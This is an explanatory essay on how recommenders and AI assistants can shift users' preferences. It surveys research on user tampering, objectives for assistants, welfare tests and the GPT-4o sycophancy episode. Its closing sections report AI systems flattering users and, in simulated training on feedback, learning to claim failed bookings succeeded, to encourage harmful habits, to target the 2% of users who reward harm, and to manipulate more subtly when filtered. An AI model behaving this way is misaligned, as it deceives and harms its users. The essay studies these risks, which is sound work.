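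Suppose each right-wing post raises this user's chance of clicking on a left-wing one by a tenth of its current value. Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average, while seven right-wing posts followed by 23 left-wing ones would get about 18. But if he saw only eight posts, annoying him with right-wing ones first would never increase the total, so the strategy is useful only to a recommender that maximizes clicks over a long enough series of posts.

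The algorithm that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained found a strategy of this kind. With both left-wing and right-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the posts identifying which side the user was on and most of the second quarter showing him the other side, and then showed him what he now preferred. For the centrist user, whose tastes it couldn't change, it mostly kept to what he already liked. A crude alternative, which chose sources at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with the most successful one, got a similar number of clicks. In this simulation, a company could have given up the manipulation without losing many clicks.

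Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. A recommender can learn user tampering if influencing users' preferences would raise its reward. It exploits user tampering if, in some situations, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if its choices did not affect later preferences. This definition describes the recommender's behaviour and does not measure how much users' tastes changed. Kasirzadeh and Evans also use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so their users may have changed their tastes, learned something or just become angry.

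### Predicting a shift before it happens

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed a way to predict how a feed would change its users' preferences before a company releases it. They tested the method on simulated users because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly to check the predictions.

In the simulation, each user's taste and each item of content is a point on a circle. The value a user gets from an item is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's taste, so it is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for the opposite. Users' tastes start at around 130°. Users choose more consistently when their tastes are near 80°, and much more consistently near 270°, which makes them more rewarding for the recommender to serve there.

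Users' tastes change according to a version of the theory of chosen preferences that applied to Iris's music lessons. Users drift towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy, while giving some weight to their current tastes. They also exaggerate how far future feeds will resemble the present one. If one kind of item is twice as common as another today, they expect it to be eight times as common in future.

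Carroll and colleagues then hid these rules from their method and gave it only the data a real platform would have, which is what each user saw and chose. They generated 10,000 histories of ten choices each under older feeds, and trained a neural network on three-quarters of them. The network estimates a user's present tastes from her history. A formula for how tastes lead to choices turns that estimate into a prediction of her next choice, and training corrects the network when the prediction is poor. The researchers have to supply the formula, because without it many different tastes could explain the same choices, much as several elasticities could explain Grace's receipts.

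To predict the effect of a new feed, a computer lets the new recommender choose what to show, samples the user's choice from the network's prediction, adds both to the history and repeats. Averaging over many runs gives the tastes that users would probably develop. The network's estimates of users' tastes were almost as accurate as those of a calculation that used the true rules. The network also predicted the effect of a completely random feed well, though the training data included no such feed. But half of the training histories came from a feed that was random four-fifths of the time, so this test was easier than a test on a real platform would be.

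### Safe shifts, and a penalty for leaving them

A prediction that users will move to 270° does not show whether the move is bad. Carroll and colleagues list a few "safe shifts" that they are fairly willing to trust and measure how far a feed departs from them, which avoids having to define bad changes. One safe shift is no change from users' initial tastes. Another is the natural shift, the change that would have happened without the recommender's influence, which they approximate with a random feed.

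They compare an item's value to a user as she is now with its value to her if her preferences had followed the safe shift. Suppose a feed has moved her preferences to 270° and shows her an item that matches them perfectly. The item is worth 1 to her now but −0.77 by her initial preferences at 130°, a gap of 1.77. If her preferences would naturally have drifted to 80°, the item is worth −0.98 by those preferences, a gap of 1.98.

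The penalized recommenders were trained on an equally weighted sum of three values, based on users' actual, initial and natural tastes, instead of on engagement alone. The table shows the totals per user. A short-sighted feed is optimized for only the next choice, while a far-sighted one is optimized for the whole sequence.

| Feed | Value by actual tastes | Value by initial tastes | Value by natural tastes | Sum |
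|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

An economist who goes by the tastes users actually develop would choose the far-sighted feed that has no penalty. That feed is the worst of the four by either of the other standards, and by their natural tastes, users would be better off watching none of it. The short-sighted feed shifted users' preferences in the same direction, though less, so a company can't avoid the problem just by shortening the recommender's horizon.

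The penalty lowers the far-sighted feed's engagement by about 30%, which leaves it 8% below that of the short-sighted feed. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but few companies would describe a 30% loss that way. Their measure of distance is unusual because it can be negative. In the last row, what users watched was worth 5.28 by their actual tastes and 6.21 by their initial ones, so the distance from the initial tastes is −0.93. This means the penalised feed suited users' initial tastes slightly better than their actual ones.

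A real company would have to calculate these scores from the network's estimates. When Carroll and colleagues did so for the far-sighted feeds, the penalised feed still scored higher. But they estimated the unpenalised feed's value by natural tastes at 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. An error like that may not matter to a company choosing between two feeds, but it is serious in a cost-benefit test of whether to have the feed at all, because it makes a loss look like a gain.

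They had also designed the simulation so that a far-sighted recommender would have an incentive to change its users' preferences, and they warn that not all real platforms will create this incentive. When they wrote, nobody had measured how much harmful influence of this kind happened in practice.

### Where Kate would have gone

The natural-shift baseline is attractive because it doesn't attribute to a feed changes that would have happened anyway. To see what it requires, suppose Kate watches videos about cooking, music and politics, and describe her tastes by the share of each that she would pick from an even selection. The simplest distance between two sets of tastes is the share of her picks that would have to switch, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. The table shows what her tastes would be after a year on each of three feeds, and what they would be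 if she had never joined the platform.

| | Cooking, music, politics (%) | Distance from initial tastes | Distance from random-feed tastes | Distance from no-platform tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial tastes | 60, 30, 10 | 0 | 15 | 25 |
| Random feed | 50, 25, 25 | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| Chronological feed | 45, 20, 35 | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| Engagement feed | 20, 75, 5 | 45 | 50 | 20 |
| No platform | 40, 55, 5 | 25 | 30 | 0 |

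Measured against a random feed, the engagement feed has shifted Kate's preferences five times as far as the chronological feed has. But if she had never joined, her friends would have taken her to concerts, and she would have come to prefer music anyway. Of the three feeds, the engagement feed leaves her closest to the preferences she would have had without joining. Even a feed that kept her tastes exactly as they were would have left her further from those preferences. With other numbers, using a random feed as the baseline could just as easily make a harmful recommender look harmless.

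A random feed differs from no feed because Kate still spends her evenings watching it. It also depends on what people upload, and they tend to upload what existing recommenders promote. A chronological feed depends on which accounts she follows and how often each one posts, and a recommender probably suggested some of those accounts. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a random feed is a substitute for their ideal, a user who could take in all the available content and had full control over how her preferences developed. That ideal also differs from life without a recommender, in which nobody would know about everything on offer.

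Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, face the same difficulty with systems that suggest places to go. They want a recommender to withhold any suggestion that would be much worse than what the traveller would have chosen alone. But their formula compares the suggestion with the best available activity, which a traveller acting alone might never find. They tested the idea on simulated travellers because nobody can observe what a real one would have experienced without the recommendation.

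### Estimating the baseline from real users

A platform can partly measure how its recommender shifts users' preferences by running an experiment. It could give a random sample of new users a random feed for several months, give the others its usual feed, and periodically ask both groups to choose from the same fixed set of videos. Keeping the set fixed would help separate a change in tastes from a change in what the feed offers. The difference between the groups' choices would show the average effect of the usual feed compared with a random one. It would not show how Kate's tastes would have changed under a different feed, or how either group's tastes would have changed without the platform. Even new users will also have spent years on other platforms.

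Existing users are harder to assess because the feed has already influenced them, perhaps with lasting effects, as on X. Carroll and colleagues suggest working backwards: using a person's later choices to estimate the tastes she arrived with, then predicting how those tastes would have developed under another feed. In their simulation, this worked somewhat less well than predicting forwards. With real users, the method would also need data from feeds quite unlike the current one, and a platform that has always maximised engagement may not have such data.

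Real data can more easily show how well a recommender serves the tastes people have when they choose than whether it changes those tastes. Uğurel and Yabe cite a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings gave consumers substantially more surplus than a common list of bestsellers. That surplus doesn't show whether the rankings were also changing consumers' tastes.

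Even a perfect estimate of the natural shift would not show that the shift was good. Left to himself, a man may gradually lose interest in everything except betting on horses. Measured against that natural shift, a feed that revived his old love of fishing would look suspicious, while one that sped up his turn to betting might not. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that using it will penalise some harmless feeds. They treat departures from the list as a warning that somebody should investigate, not as a judgement about welfare.

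### Keeping tastes as they are

Initial tastes are easier to define than natural ones, and a designer could simply try to preserve them. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, work out when this is possible. They represent a user's tastes p and an item q as arrows of length 1. She likes the item by the amount p·q, the cosine of the angle between them. After she sees it, her tastes point in the direction of

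p + η(p·q)q

where η measures how impressionable she is. She moves towards items she likes and away from items she dislikes.

In this model, a recommender can please a user simply by finding something she mildly likes and showing it to her repeatedly. Suppose η is 0.1 and an item lies at 60° to her tastes, so that her liking for it is only 0.5. If the recommender shows her nothing else, her liking rises to 0.83 after ten viewings and 0.97 after twenty. The model leaves out boredom, which Dean and Morgenstern note would have the opposite effect, so real users would be harder to please this way.

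Dean and Morgenstern therefore aim to keep p as close as possible to where it started. Always showing the user the item nearest to her tastes fails, because she drifts towards it. Instead, they mix items so that their pulls cancel out. If two films lie 30° to either side of her tastes, choosing between them by coin toss tends to keep her in the middle. With two films placed like this, the method works only if the angle is below 45°. At 60°, for example, any small move towards one film makes her like it more and the other less, and she drifts away. The catalogue must therefore contain items on different sides of her tastes and not too far from them, which may be hard if her tastes are unusual. They also have to assume that people become less impressionable over time, because otherwise each new film would keep shifting her tastes a little.

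The same model gives another reason to doubt that random feeds are a neutral baseline. Dean and Morgenstern cite work by Jan Hązła and colleagues, who showed that if everyone sees the same randomly chosen content and reacts in this way, the population will almost certainly split into two opposing camps in the long run.

Keeping tastes stable goes further than using them as the baseline of a compensation test. The test would judge a feed by how well its content suits Kate's initial tastes, while the goal of stability counts any change in her tastes against the feed, even one she welcomes. The two standards are easy to confuse in Dean and Morgenstern's model because only recommendations change people there. If Kate's friends gave her a love of music, training a recommender to keep her tastes stable would reward it for undoing that change. Kasirzadeh and Evans make a related objection to a recommender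 that relies on a frozen record of a user's tastes. If the user takes up politics on her own, it will keep treating her as if she had no interest in it.

### Removing the reason to change them

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, let tastes change but try to ensure that the recommender gains nothing by changing them. Their example is a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts, with a person standing on the short path. Going the long way round earns 1 point, while pushing the person into the river and taking the short path earns 10. Farquhar and colleagues have the robot calculate its reward as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does. Pushing then earns nothing, so the robot goes the long way round. If the person falls in without being pushed, it takes the short path.

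For a recommender, the person's place on the path corresponds to the user's preferences. Suppose a video would make Kate more interested in politics and lead to 20 extra clicks on political videos. Those clicks don't count towards the recommender's reward, which is calculated as if her tastes had developed naturally. This is a path-specific objective because it counts the effects of a recommendation on clicks except those that come from a change in her preferences.

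Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to specify the natural tastes. A designer can simulate how they would have developed under a recommender she trusts, apply a rule for how tastes usually develop, or hold them at their present values. No experiment can identify the right answer more than one step ahead without further assumptions. But any of the three removes the incentive, even if inaccurate, as long as it doesn't depend on what the recommender does. This is an advantage over using the natural shift to measure harm, where an inaccurate baseline gives the wrong result.

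They tested all three in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which people grow fonder of whatever they see. Each slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift. An accurate recommender changes people more than an inaccurate one because it shows them the same topics again and again, whether or not it is rewarded for changing them.

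Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if unintended influence is harmless. Farquhar and colleagues say this is hard to prove, but suggest the assumption may be reasonable for political preferences, which already withstand pressure from many directions. The experiment on X gives some reason for doubt, since users' answers to political questions changed within seven weeks of the algorithm being switched on, and this could have happened without the algorithm having any incentive to change them.

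## Choosing an objective for an assistant that can change its user

People hire tutors, therapists and personal trainers to help them change, and may want the same from an AI assistant. Removing the assistant's reason to change its user could therefore take away something the user wants. Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it overrides what she wants now. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may have learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well, and she will be truly satisfied with the result.

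### More than one reward function

Engineers often model such a system as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores every step. The goal of training is to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward.

Carroll and colleagues add a cognitive state θ, which covers anything about the person that affects how she judges the assistant's actions. Each cognitive state comes with its own reward function, and the assistant's action a can change both the state of the world s and the person:

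(s, θ) → (s′, θ′), with probabilities that depend on a

We can call a person in one cognitive state a "self". Two selves may differ in their tastes, moods or beliefs. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count a change of belief as a change of reward, but they doubt that current methods of learning rewards from people's feedback can tell the two apart.

A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by the reward functions of every self the person could become under some policy. If one policy is best by all these reward functions, the designer doesn't have to choose among them.

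A designer who treats θ as part of the world and writes a single reward function that depends on it must still decide whether the present self, the next one or some other self should score each step. Carroll and colleagues prove that once a designer has decided how to score whole histories, an ordinary Markov decision process can represent the decision. Their result holds for any scoring rule the designer chooses, so it gives no grounds for choosing one over another.

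### Bob over three steps

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if it does nothing, he is his natural self. Natural Bob rates a step with conspiracy content −100, and converted Bob rates it 100. For a step without that content, we can use 10 for natural Bob and −100 for converted Bob, the values in another example that Carroll and colleagues call mathematically identical.

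| When the assistant shows the content | Total by initial preferences | Total moment by moment | Total by final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| At step 3 only | −80 | −80 | −100 |
| At steps 2 and 3 | −190 | 10 | 100 |
| At every step | −300 | 100 | 300 |

In the last row, natural Bob would give all three steps −100. Under the moment-by-moment standard, he judges only the first step, and the converted Bob judges the other two. Under the final-preferences standard, the converted Bob judges all three. None of the four plans the table leaves out is best by any of these standards. The assistant should therefore leave Bob alone if it serves his initial preferences, and convert him at once if it serves his moment-by-moment or final preferences.

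The last column scores each plan by the preferences it produces, as Fisher and McGowan wanted to do with advertising. This differs from the later-taste baseline of an efficiency test, which would apply the converted Bob's preferences to every row, so never showing him the content would score −300. The last column therefore compares 30 from one Bob with 300 from another, and the moment-by-moment column adds the two Bobs' scores together. Dividing all of the converted Bob's rewards by 20 would not change his choices, but converting him would then score −90 moment by moment and 15 by final preferences, and leaving him alone would be best by every standard.

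A defender of the moment-by-moment total could reply that if Bob really minded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would have scored it much lower than −100. Carroll and colleagues answer that natural Bob would then have to make his score more negative as the number of future steps grew. The converted Bob could scale up his own scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

They also show that the moment-by-moment total can go against the wishes of every self. Suppose a person's initial self gives 5 to a step in which the assistant does nothing and 0 to a step in which it influences him. Once influenced, he gives 25 to the first kind of step and 20 to the second. Both selves prefer that the assistant do nothing. Over three steps, doing nothing scores 15, while influencing him twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The assistant gets the higher total by producing a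 self who scores both kinds of step higher.

### When a longer horizon rewards influence

Over two steps, the moment-by-moment total would have been 0 for converting Bob and 20 for leaving him alone, so adding a third step reverses the result. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two possible selves, a finite number of states and no randomness. In these cases, only a particular action turns the first self into the second, and nothing turns him back. Let r₀ be the highest long-run average reward per step that the assistant could earn without ever changing the person, and r₁ an average it could earn after changing him. If r₁ is greater than r₀, then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximises the moment-by-moment total will change him.

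Suppose Bob's conversion is permanent. The loss from converting him is fixed, while the gain grows with each further step. Over n steps, converting him scores 100n − 200 and leaving him alone scores 10n. If natural Bob hated the idea so much that he gave the first step −10,000, converting him would still score more over 113 or more steps. No single objection, however strong, can protect him indefinitely, because he can register it only while he still holds it.

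Short horizons aren't necessarily safe. In another of their examples, a recommender can show news or clickbait. Clickbait brings more reward now but leaves users disillusioned, so only a system that optimizes for the next step alone chooses it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon may also make it worthwhile for a system to build up an addiction, which takes time.

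It can even be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. Carroll and colleagues argue that a recommender that appears to consider only one choice at a time can end up choosing as if it had planned the whole session. They argue this will happen if it always picks the video with the highest predicted viewing time for the whole session, and the company keeps retraining the predictions on the results until they are accurate enough. Those predictions depend on what the recommender will show afterwards.

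### The poet and the personal trainer

Serving initial preferences protects Bob, but it does harm in a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, though his assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it and rates every further step −10. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will still make him a poet and keep him one. Tying an assistant to its user's initial preferences therefore doesn't always remove its reason to change him. This assistant changes Derek into someone who rejects his initial preferences, because that is the only way to satisfy them.

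Judging outcomes by the user's final preferences works no better. The assistant keeps Derek writing until just before the end and then lets him stop. His ambition returns, and he approves of the years he spent on poetry. Maximizing the moment-by-moment total gave the wrong result for Bob, but it would have the assistant leave Derek alone.

Diana's case is harder for anyone who hopes to find the right formula. She is tired and scrolling on her couch, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges now, but once she has exercised and has more energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Her case has the same mathematics as Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the assistant should not convert Bob, but any formula that uses only the rewards and the rules of change must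 treat them alike. A compensation test would also produce the same result for both if Diana and Bob named the same sums of money before and after.

Carroll and colleagues accept that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different, such as false claims in the conspiracy videos, but they doubt that designers could put everything relevant into the rewards. A designer who knew she was building a personal trainer could choose a suitable objective by hand. The designer of a general assistant would not know in advance which user to design for, because the assistant may help Bob in the morning and Diana in the afternoon.

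### The eight objectives

The table compares the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues consider. R(t; θ) is the reward that self θ gives to step t, and the sums run over all steps. θ₀ is the initial self, θ_t the self at step t and θ_H the self at the end. N_t(θ) is the probability that the person would be self θ at step t if the assistant did nothing.

| Objective | Formula | What the assistant does with Bob | Main weakness |
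|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time (moment by moment) | Σ R(t; θ_t) | Converts him | Rewards creating selves who are easy to please |
| Final | Σ R(t; θ_H) | Converts him | Ignores the objections of earlier selves |
| Initial | Σ R(t; θ₀) | Nothing, unless he starts as a conspiracy theorist | Locks in old preferences and can make later selves miserable |
| Natural shifts | Σ Σ N_t(θ) · R(t; θ) | Nothing | Can't aim to improve on how preferences would have developed anyway, and still makes Derek a poet |
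| Constrained real-time | Σ R(t; θ_t), provided that θ develops as if the assistant did nothing | Nothing | Rules out all influence, good or bad |
| Myopic | R(t; θ_t), one step at a time | Nothing, unless he is already a conspiracy theorist | Ignores delayed harm, as with clickbait |
| Privileged | Σ R(t; κ) for one chosen self κ | Depends on κ | Somebody has to choose κ |
| ParetoUD | Every self rates the policy at least as high as inaction, and no other such policy is a Pareto improvement on it | Nothing | Often permits only inaction |

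Designers may use one of these objectives without having chosen it. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come closest to the real-time objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Developers who learn what a user wants at the start and then train a system to deliver it over many conversations are close to the initial objective. Chatbots are usually trained on people's comparisons of finished answers. This resembles the final objective if each word counts as a step, because the judges have already read the whole answer, and the myopic objective if each answer counts as a step.

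An assistant can lock in a user's preferences even when a company regularly asks users what they want. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the assistant first learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy content. If he stops believing the theories anyway, it will try to convert him back. The next survey will probably find him a conspiracy theorist again, so retraining on the new answers will change nothing.

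### A veto for every self

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, developed from an idea in the ethics of nudging. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein suggested that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that she is better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected that the nudge might have manipulated her judgement, and proposed that she should approve both before and after. Carroll and colleagues extend this requirement to whole policies and to every self the person could become.

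Let V(π; θ) be the total reward that self θ expects from policy π, and let π₀ be inaction, which here means that the assistant might as well not exist. A policy is unambiguously desirable, the "UD" in the name, if

V(π; θ) ≥ V(π₀; θ) for every reachable θ

Inaction always passes this test, so the paper also requires Pareto efficiency. The assistant must choose a policy that passes, and it can't choose one if some self prefers another passing policy and no self likes that other policy less. It may therefore do nothing only if no other passing policy would be a Pareto improvement over inaction.

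The test doesn't need to compare one self's rewards with another's. If we again divide the converted Bob's rewards by 20, that doesn't change whether any self ranks a policy above or below inaction. The test also doesn't rule out influence. In their example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the AI system could encourage either. Taylor would prefer whichever career Taylor ended up in, but every version of Taylor thinks that staying undecided is worst. Both careers therefore pass, and the test doesn't rank one above the other.

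It also works well on some of the earlier cases. Cutting the monopolist's advertisements from four to two passes, because it raised surplus whether measured by buyers' tastes before the campaign, after it or at any point in between. Ben's loop can't start, because the Ben who has lived with the service vetoes its introduction. The patient seller fails if he means to leave Helen with her new basket for good, because the original Helen judges his whole plan, not only its first step.

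But if any self prefers inaction to every other policy, only inaction passes. Natural Bob gives inaction 30, the highest score he can give any three-step plan, so the assistant must do nothing. Diana's trainer can never nudge her, because her tired self would object. Iris would veto her own music lessons, because by her initial tastes the lessons and the concert together lose $20. The test can therefore block both manipulation and the kind of influence people seek from tutors and trainers.

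Selves who may never exist also have a veto. Suppose Taylor's assistant gains the ability to turn her into someone who wants above all to remain undecided. The assistant has no plan to do this, but because it could, that possible self now vetoes both careers. A more capable assistant may therefore have fewer permissible policies than a less capable one, even if it would use its new abilities carefully.

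One could give the selves weights instead of vetoes, as Pettigrew does in his theory of how people should make decisions that will change them. Let w be the weight on the converted Bob. Converting him for all three steps then scores −300(1 − w) + 300w, and leaving him alone scores 30(1 − w) − 300w. The assistant should convert him if w is more than about 0.35. Weighting allows some influence that a veto would block, but again compares the two Bobs' rewards on one scale, and somebody has to choose w.

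### What counts as doing nothing

ParetoUD requires a choice of starting point instead of a choice between selves. Suppose that Bob's feed already shows him conspiracy theories at every step, and the assistant's job is to filter them. Doing nothing now means leaving the feed as it is. The converted Bob gives that 300, the most he can give any plan, so he vetoes any filtering. The rewards are the same as before, but the test now rules out removing the conspiracy theories. Like the compensation tests, it therefore leaves Ann's service in whatever state it is already in.

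Carroll and colleagues had to make such a choice in the clickbait example, where the recommender must show something. They counted showing news as inaction because a recommender based on users' votes would probably show it by default, though they admit this is somewhat arbitrary. With this starting point, ParetoUD recommends news.

For an assistant that Bob has used for a year, inaction could mean not responding today, behaving as it did yesterday, or never having been part of his life. The last comes closest to Carroll and colleagues' definition, but it is hard to estimate for the same reasons as the natural shift in Kate's tastes. They recommend extra caution where inaction is hard to define. More broadly, they think designers must either accept an assistant that does too little or judge for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic, because people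 help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

### Leaving conflicts unranked

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a different unanimity test in 2009, based on choices instead of rewards. They allow a person's choices to depend on conditions that don't change the options themselves, such as which item comes first on a menu. By their criterion, x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any condition the analyst accepts as relevant. If she sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other, the criterion doesn't rank them.

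An analyst can use the criterion to measure gains and losses without a theory of true preferences, though often only within a range. If we treat the periods before and after Ann has lived with the service as two conditions, the service is worth between −$30 and +$20 a month to her, so the criterion ranks neither having it nor going without it above the other. Beck reached a similar range for the boiler by treating preferences as imprecise evidence.

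For Bob, the criterion doesn't rank a life with conspiracy theories against one without them, so it permits both. ParetoUD permits only inaction because it uses the starting point to settle the disagreement. This makes ParetoUD more useful to a designer, whose assistant has to do something, but it also gives whoever defines inaction more power over the result.

Manipulation also affects the two tests differently. Suppose every choice Bob makes shows that he is better off without the content. If a company then gets him to choose it, his choices conflict, and the content is no longer worse for him by Bernheim and Rangel's criterion. Under ParetoUD, the ability to create another self can only add a veto against the company's plans. Bernheim and Rangel do let analysts exclude choices that people make under a misunderstanding, which would help if the company lied to Bob, but not if it merely changed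 what he likes.

### Influence as an externality

A designer can apply these tests to her own assistant, but other people's systems may also change what Bob wants. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) treats this as a problem for the second welfare theorem, under which markets can produce any Pareto-efficient outcome after suitable transfers. The paper concerns economies where some AI systems are much more capable than the institutions that govern them.

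In Perrier's version, an outcome gives each person a bundle of goods and rights. Markets can support it if there are prices, transfers and rights under which everyone would freely choose the bundle meant for them. This holds under seven joint conditions:

- **Convexity:** preferences and technologies are suitably well behaved, as in the original theorem.
- **Stable moral status:** it is settled which agents' welfare counts, including whether any AI systems' does.
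- **Non-fungible rights:** the government assigns rights directly if no amount of goods could make up for losing them.
- **Welfare selection:** if an agent acts on different preferences in different contexts, a stable rule selects which ones count.
- **Non-manipulation:** nobody changes another agent's preferences in ways that undermine the outcome.
- **Governed self-modification:** rules cover how AI systems may alter themselves.
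- **Verification:** institutions can confirm that they have the intended outcome and not an imitation of it.

The fifth condition rules out what Perrier calls a manipulation externality. Let Φ be the process that turns a person's history, including what she has experienced and learned, into her preferences. Another agent imposes this externality on her if its action changes Φ and, as a result, changes which available bundles she strictly prefers to the one intended for her. The change counts only if nobody has anticipated, priced or compensated for it, and no system of rights covers it.

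Suppose that in an efficient outcome, Grace splits her $100 equally between beef and chicken. A company's AI system then makes her want to spend 80% on chicken. At the same prices, she can now afford a basket she likes better than the equal split, so the market no longer produces that outcome. An ordinary externality, such as smoke, makes Grace worse off by her own preferences, whereas the externality from the AI system changes the preferences that an economist would use to measure the harm.

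An advantage of the definition is that it depends on who changed Grace's tastes, so no one has to show first that her new ones are worse. A law based on it could give people a right over how others shape their preferences. Perrier describes the externality as covering only changes that another agent brings about strategically, but the formal condition doesn't require strategy or intention. Taken literally, it could cover the influence of the friends who took Kate to concerts, unless the system of rights allowed that influence.

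An economist who uses the definition still needs a baseline, which is the preferences people have before anyone interferes. She uses them to judge whether the original outcome is efficient, and compares later preferences with them. If a company has been shaping Grace's tastes for ten years, its influence is already part of Φ. Perrier also exempts changes that come from public information or from a person's own "admissible learning", so somebody must decide beforehand which learning is admissible. Compensation also requires choosing which preferences to use, because natural Bob would demand payment for his conversion, while the converted Bob might pay to keep it.

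More surprisingly, Perrier also counts a change as benign if the person then prefers nothing in her budget to the bundle meant for her. By this definition, it would be benign for an AI system to make Grace fonder of her present basket, or to change her tastes to suit a basket she would otherwise have refused. The definition makes sense if the question is whether markets can sustain an outcome, since contented people have no reason to trade away from it. But it exempts the case that worried Gintis, in which people learn to want what is on offer.

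The fourth condition could supply a baseline if an institution wrote one into it. Perrier requires the rule that selects preferences to depend on publicly verifiable facts, because other agents might manipulate the context. For example, a court could use Bob's preferences from the day before he installed his assistant. That rule would be clear and hard to manipulate. It would protect Bob from conversion, and it would also keep Derek writing poetry.

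## Chatbots that flatter, befriend and persuade

A court that judged Bob's assistant by his preferences from the day before he installed it would at least know that the assistant had not shaped them. Companies that build chatbots usually decide how a chatbot should behave by measuring approval, continued use and payment among people who have already talked to it, and whose preferences it may therefore have shaped.

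### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, scoring their responses with several reward signals. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company believes that several changes together weakened its main signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that the buttons probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It is unclear how much the buttons contributed, because this was an early assessment and the update also changed how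 the model used memory and recent data. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes an earlier statement in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and sided with the users. It later called this the wrong decision.

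The approval could have misled OpenAI even if nobody's tastes had changed. Suppose Leo asks a chatbot about his business plan and it calls the plan brilliant. He clicks thumbs-up because he thinks the opinion is honest. If he found out that the chatbot praises every plan, he would value the answer much less, though he would still want the same thing from it. In principle, an economist can handle this case by using the value Leo would put on the answer if he knew the facts. If Leo already knows the praise is flattery and enjoys it anyway, his approval is good evidence of his present tastes, and anyone who objects to the flattery needs a reason other than those tastes.

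### What a model learns from approval

Some months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had simulated what could happen if a company trained a chatbot on such clicks (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They took a small model that had already had safety training, used other language models to play the users and rate its answers, and repeatedly retrained it on the ratings. Within a few rounds, it had learned to encourage users who wanted support for a harmful habit. It also learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, and to agree with users' political views, however extreme.

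Users' approval meant something different in each setting. A user who wrongly believed he had a ticket had the same tastes as before. Encouragement may not have changed either the beliefs or the tastes of a user who wanted it. The setting that came closest to a change of taste involved users who were unsure whether to try something harmful. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. Those who did gave better ratings because Williams and colleagues had assumed they would enjoy it, an assumption the researchers admit is unrealistic.

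They also ran a version in which only 2% of users would reward harmful answers. The model learned to recognise these users from what it knew about them and behaved well with nearly everyone else, so the problem would not show up in an average rating. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, so 2% would be 10 million people, though nobody knows the real share. Adding safety data to the training did little to stop the harmful behaviour. Having another model filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes led the chatbot to learn subtler forms of manipulation.

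Williams and colleagues presented the work at a machine-learning conference in 2025. Because they invented the users, the work shows what training on approval can do, but not how often real people reward a chatbot for misleading them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on that in *Who's in Charge?*. Several of them worked at Anthropic, and they used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

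In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than average. This doesn't show that the risky content caused the approval, because people who talk to a chatbot about their relationships may rate it more generously than people who ask it to fix a spreadsheet. Some people sent messages that Claude had drafted for them and regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". People tend to feel this kind of regret only after they have given their rating.

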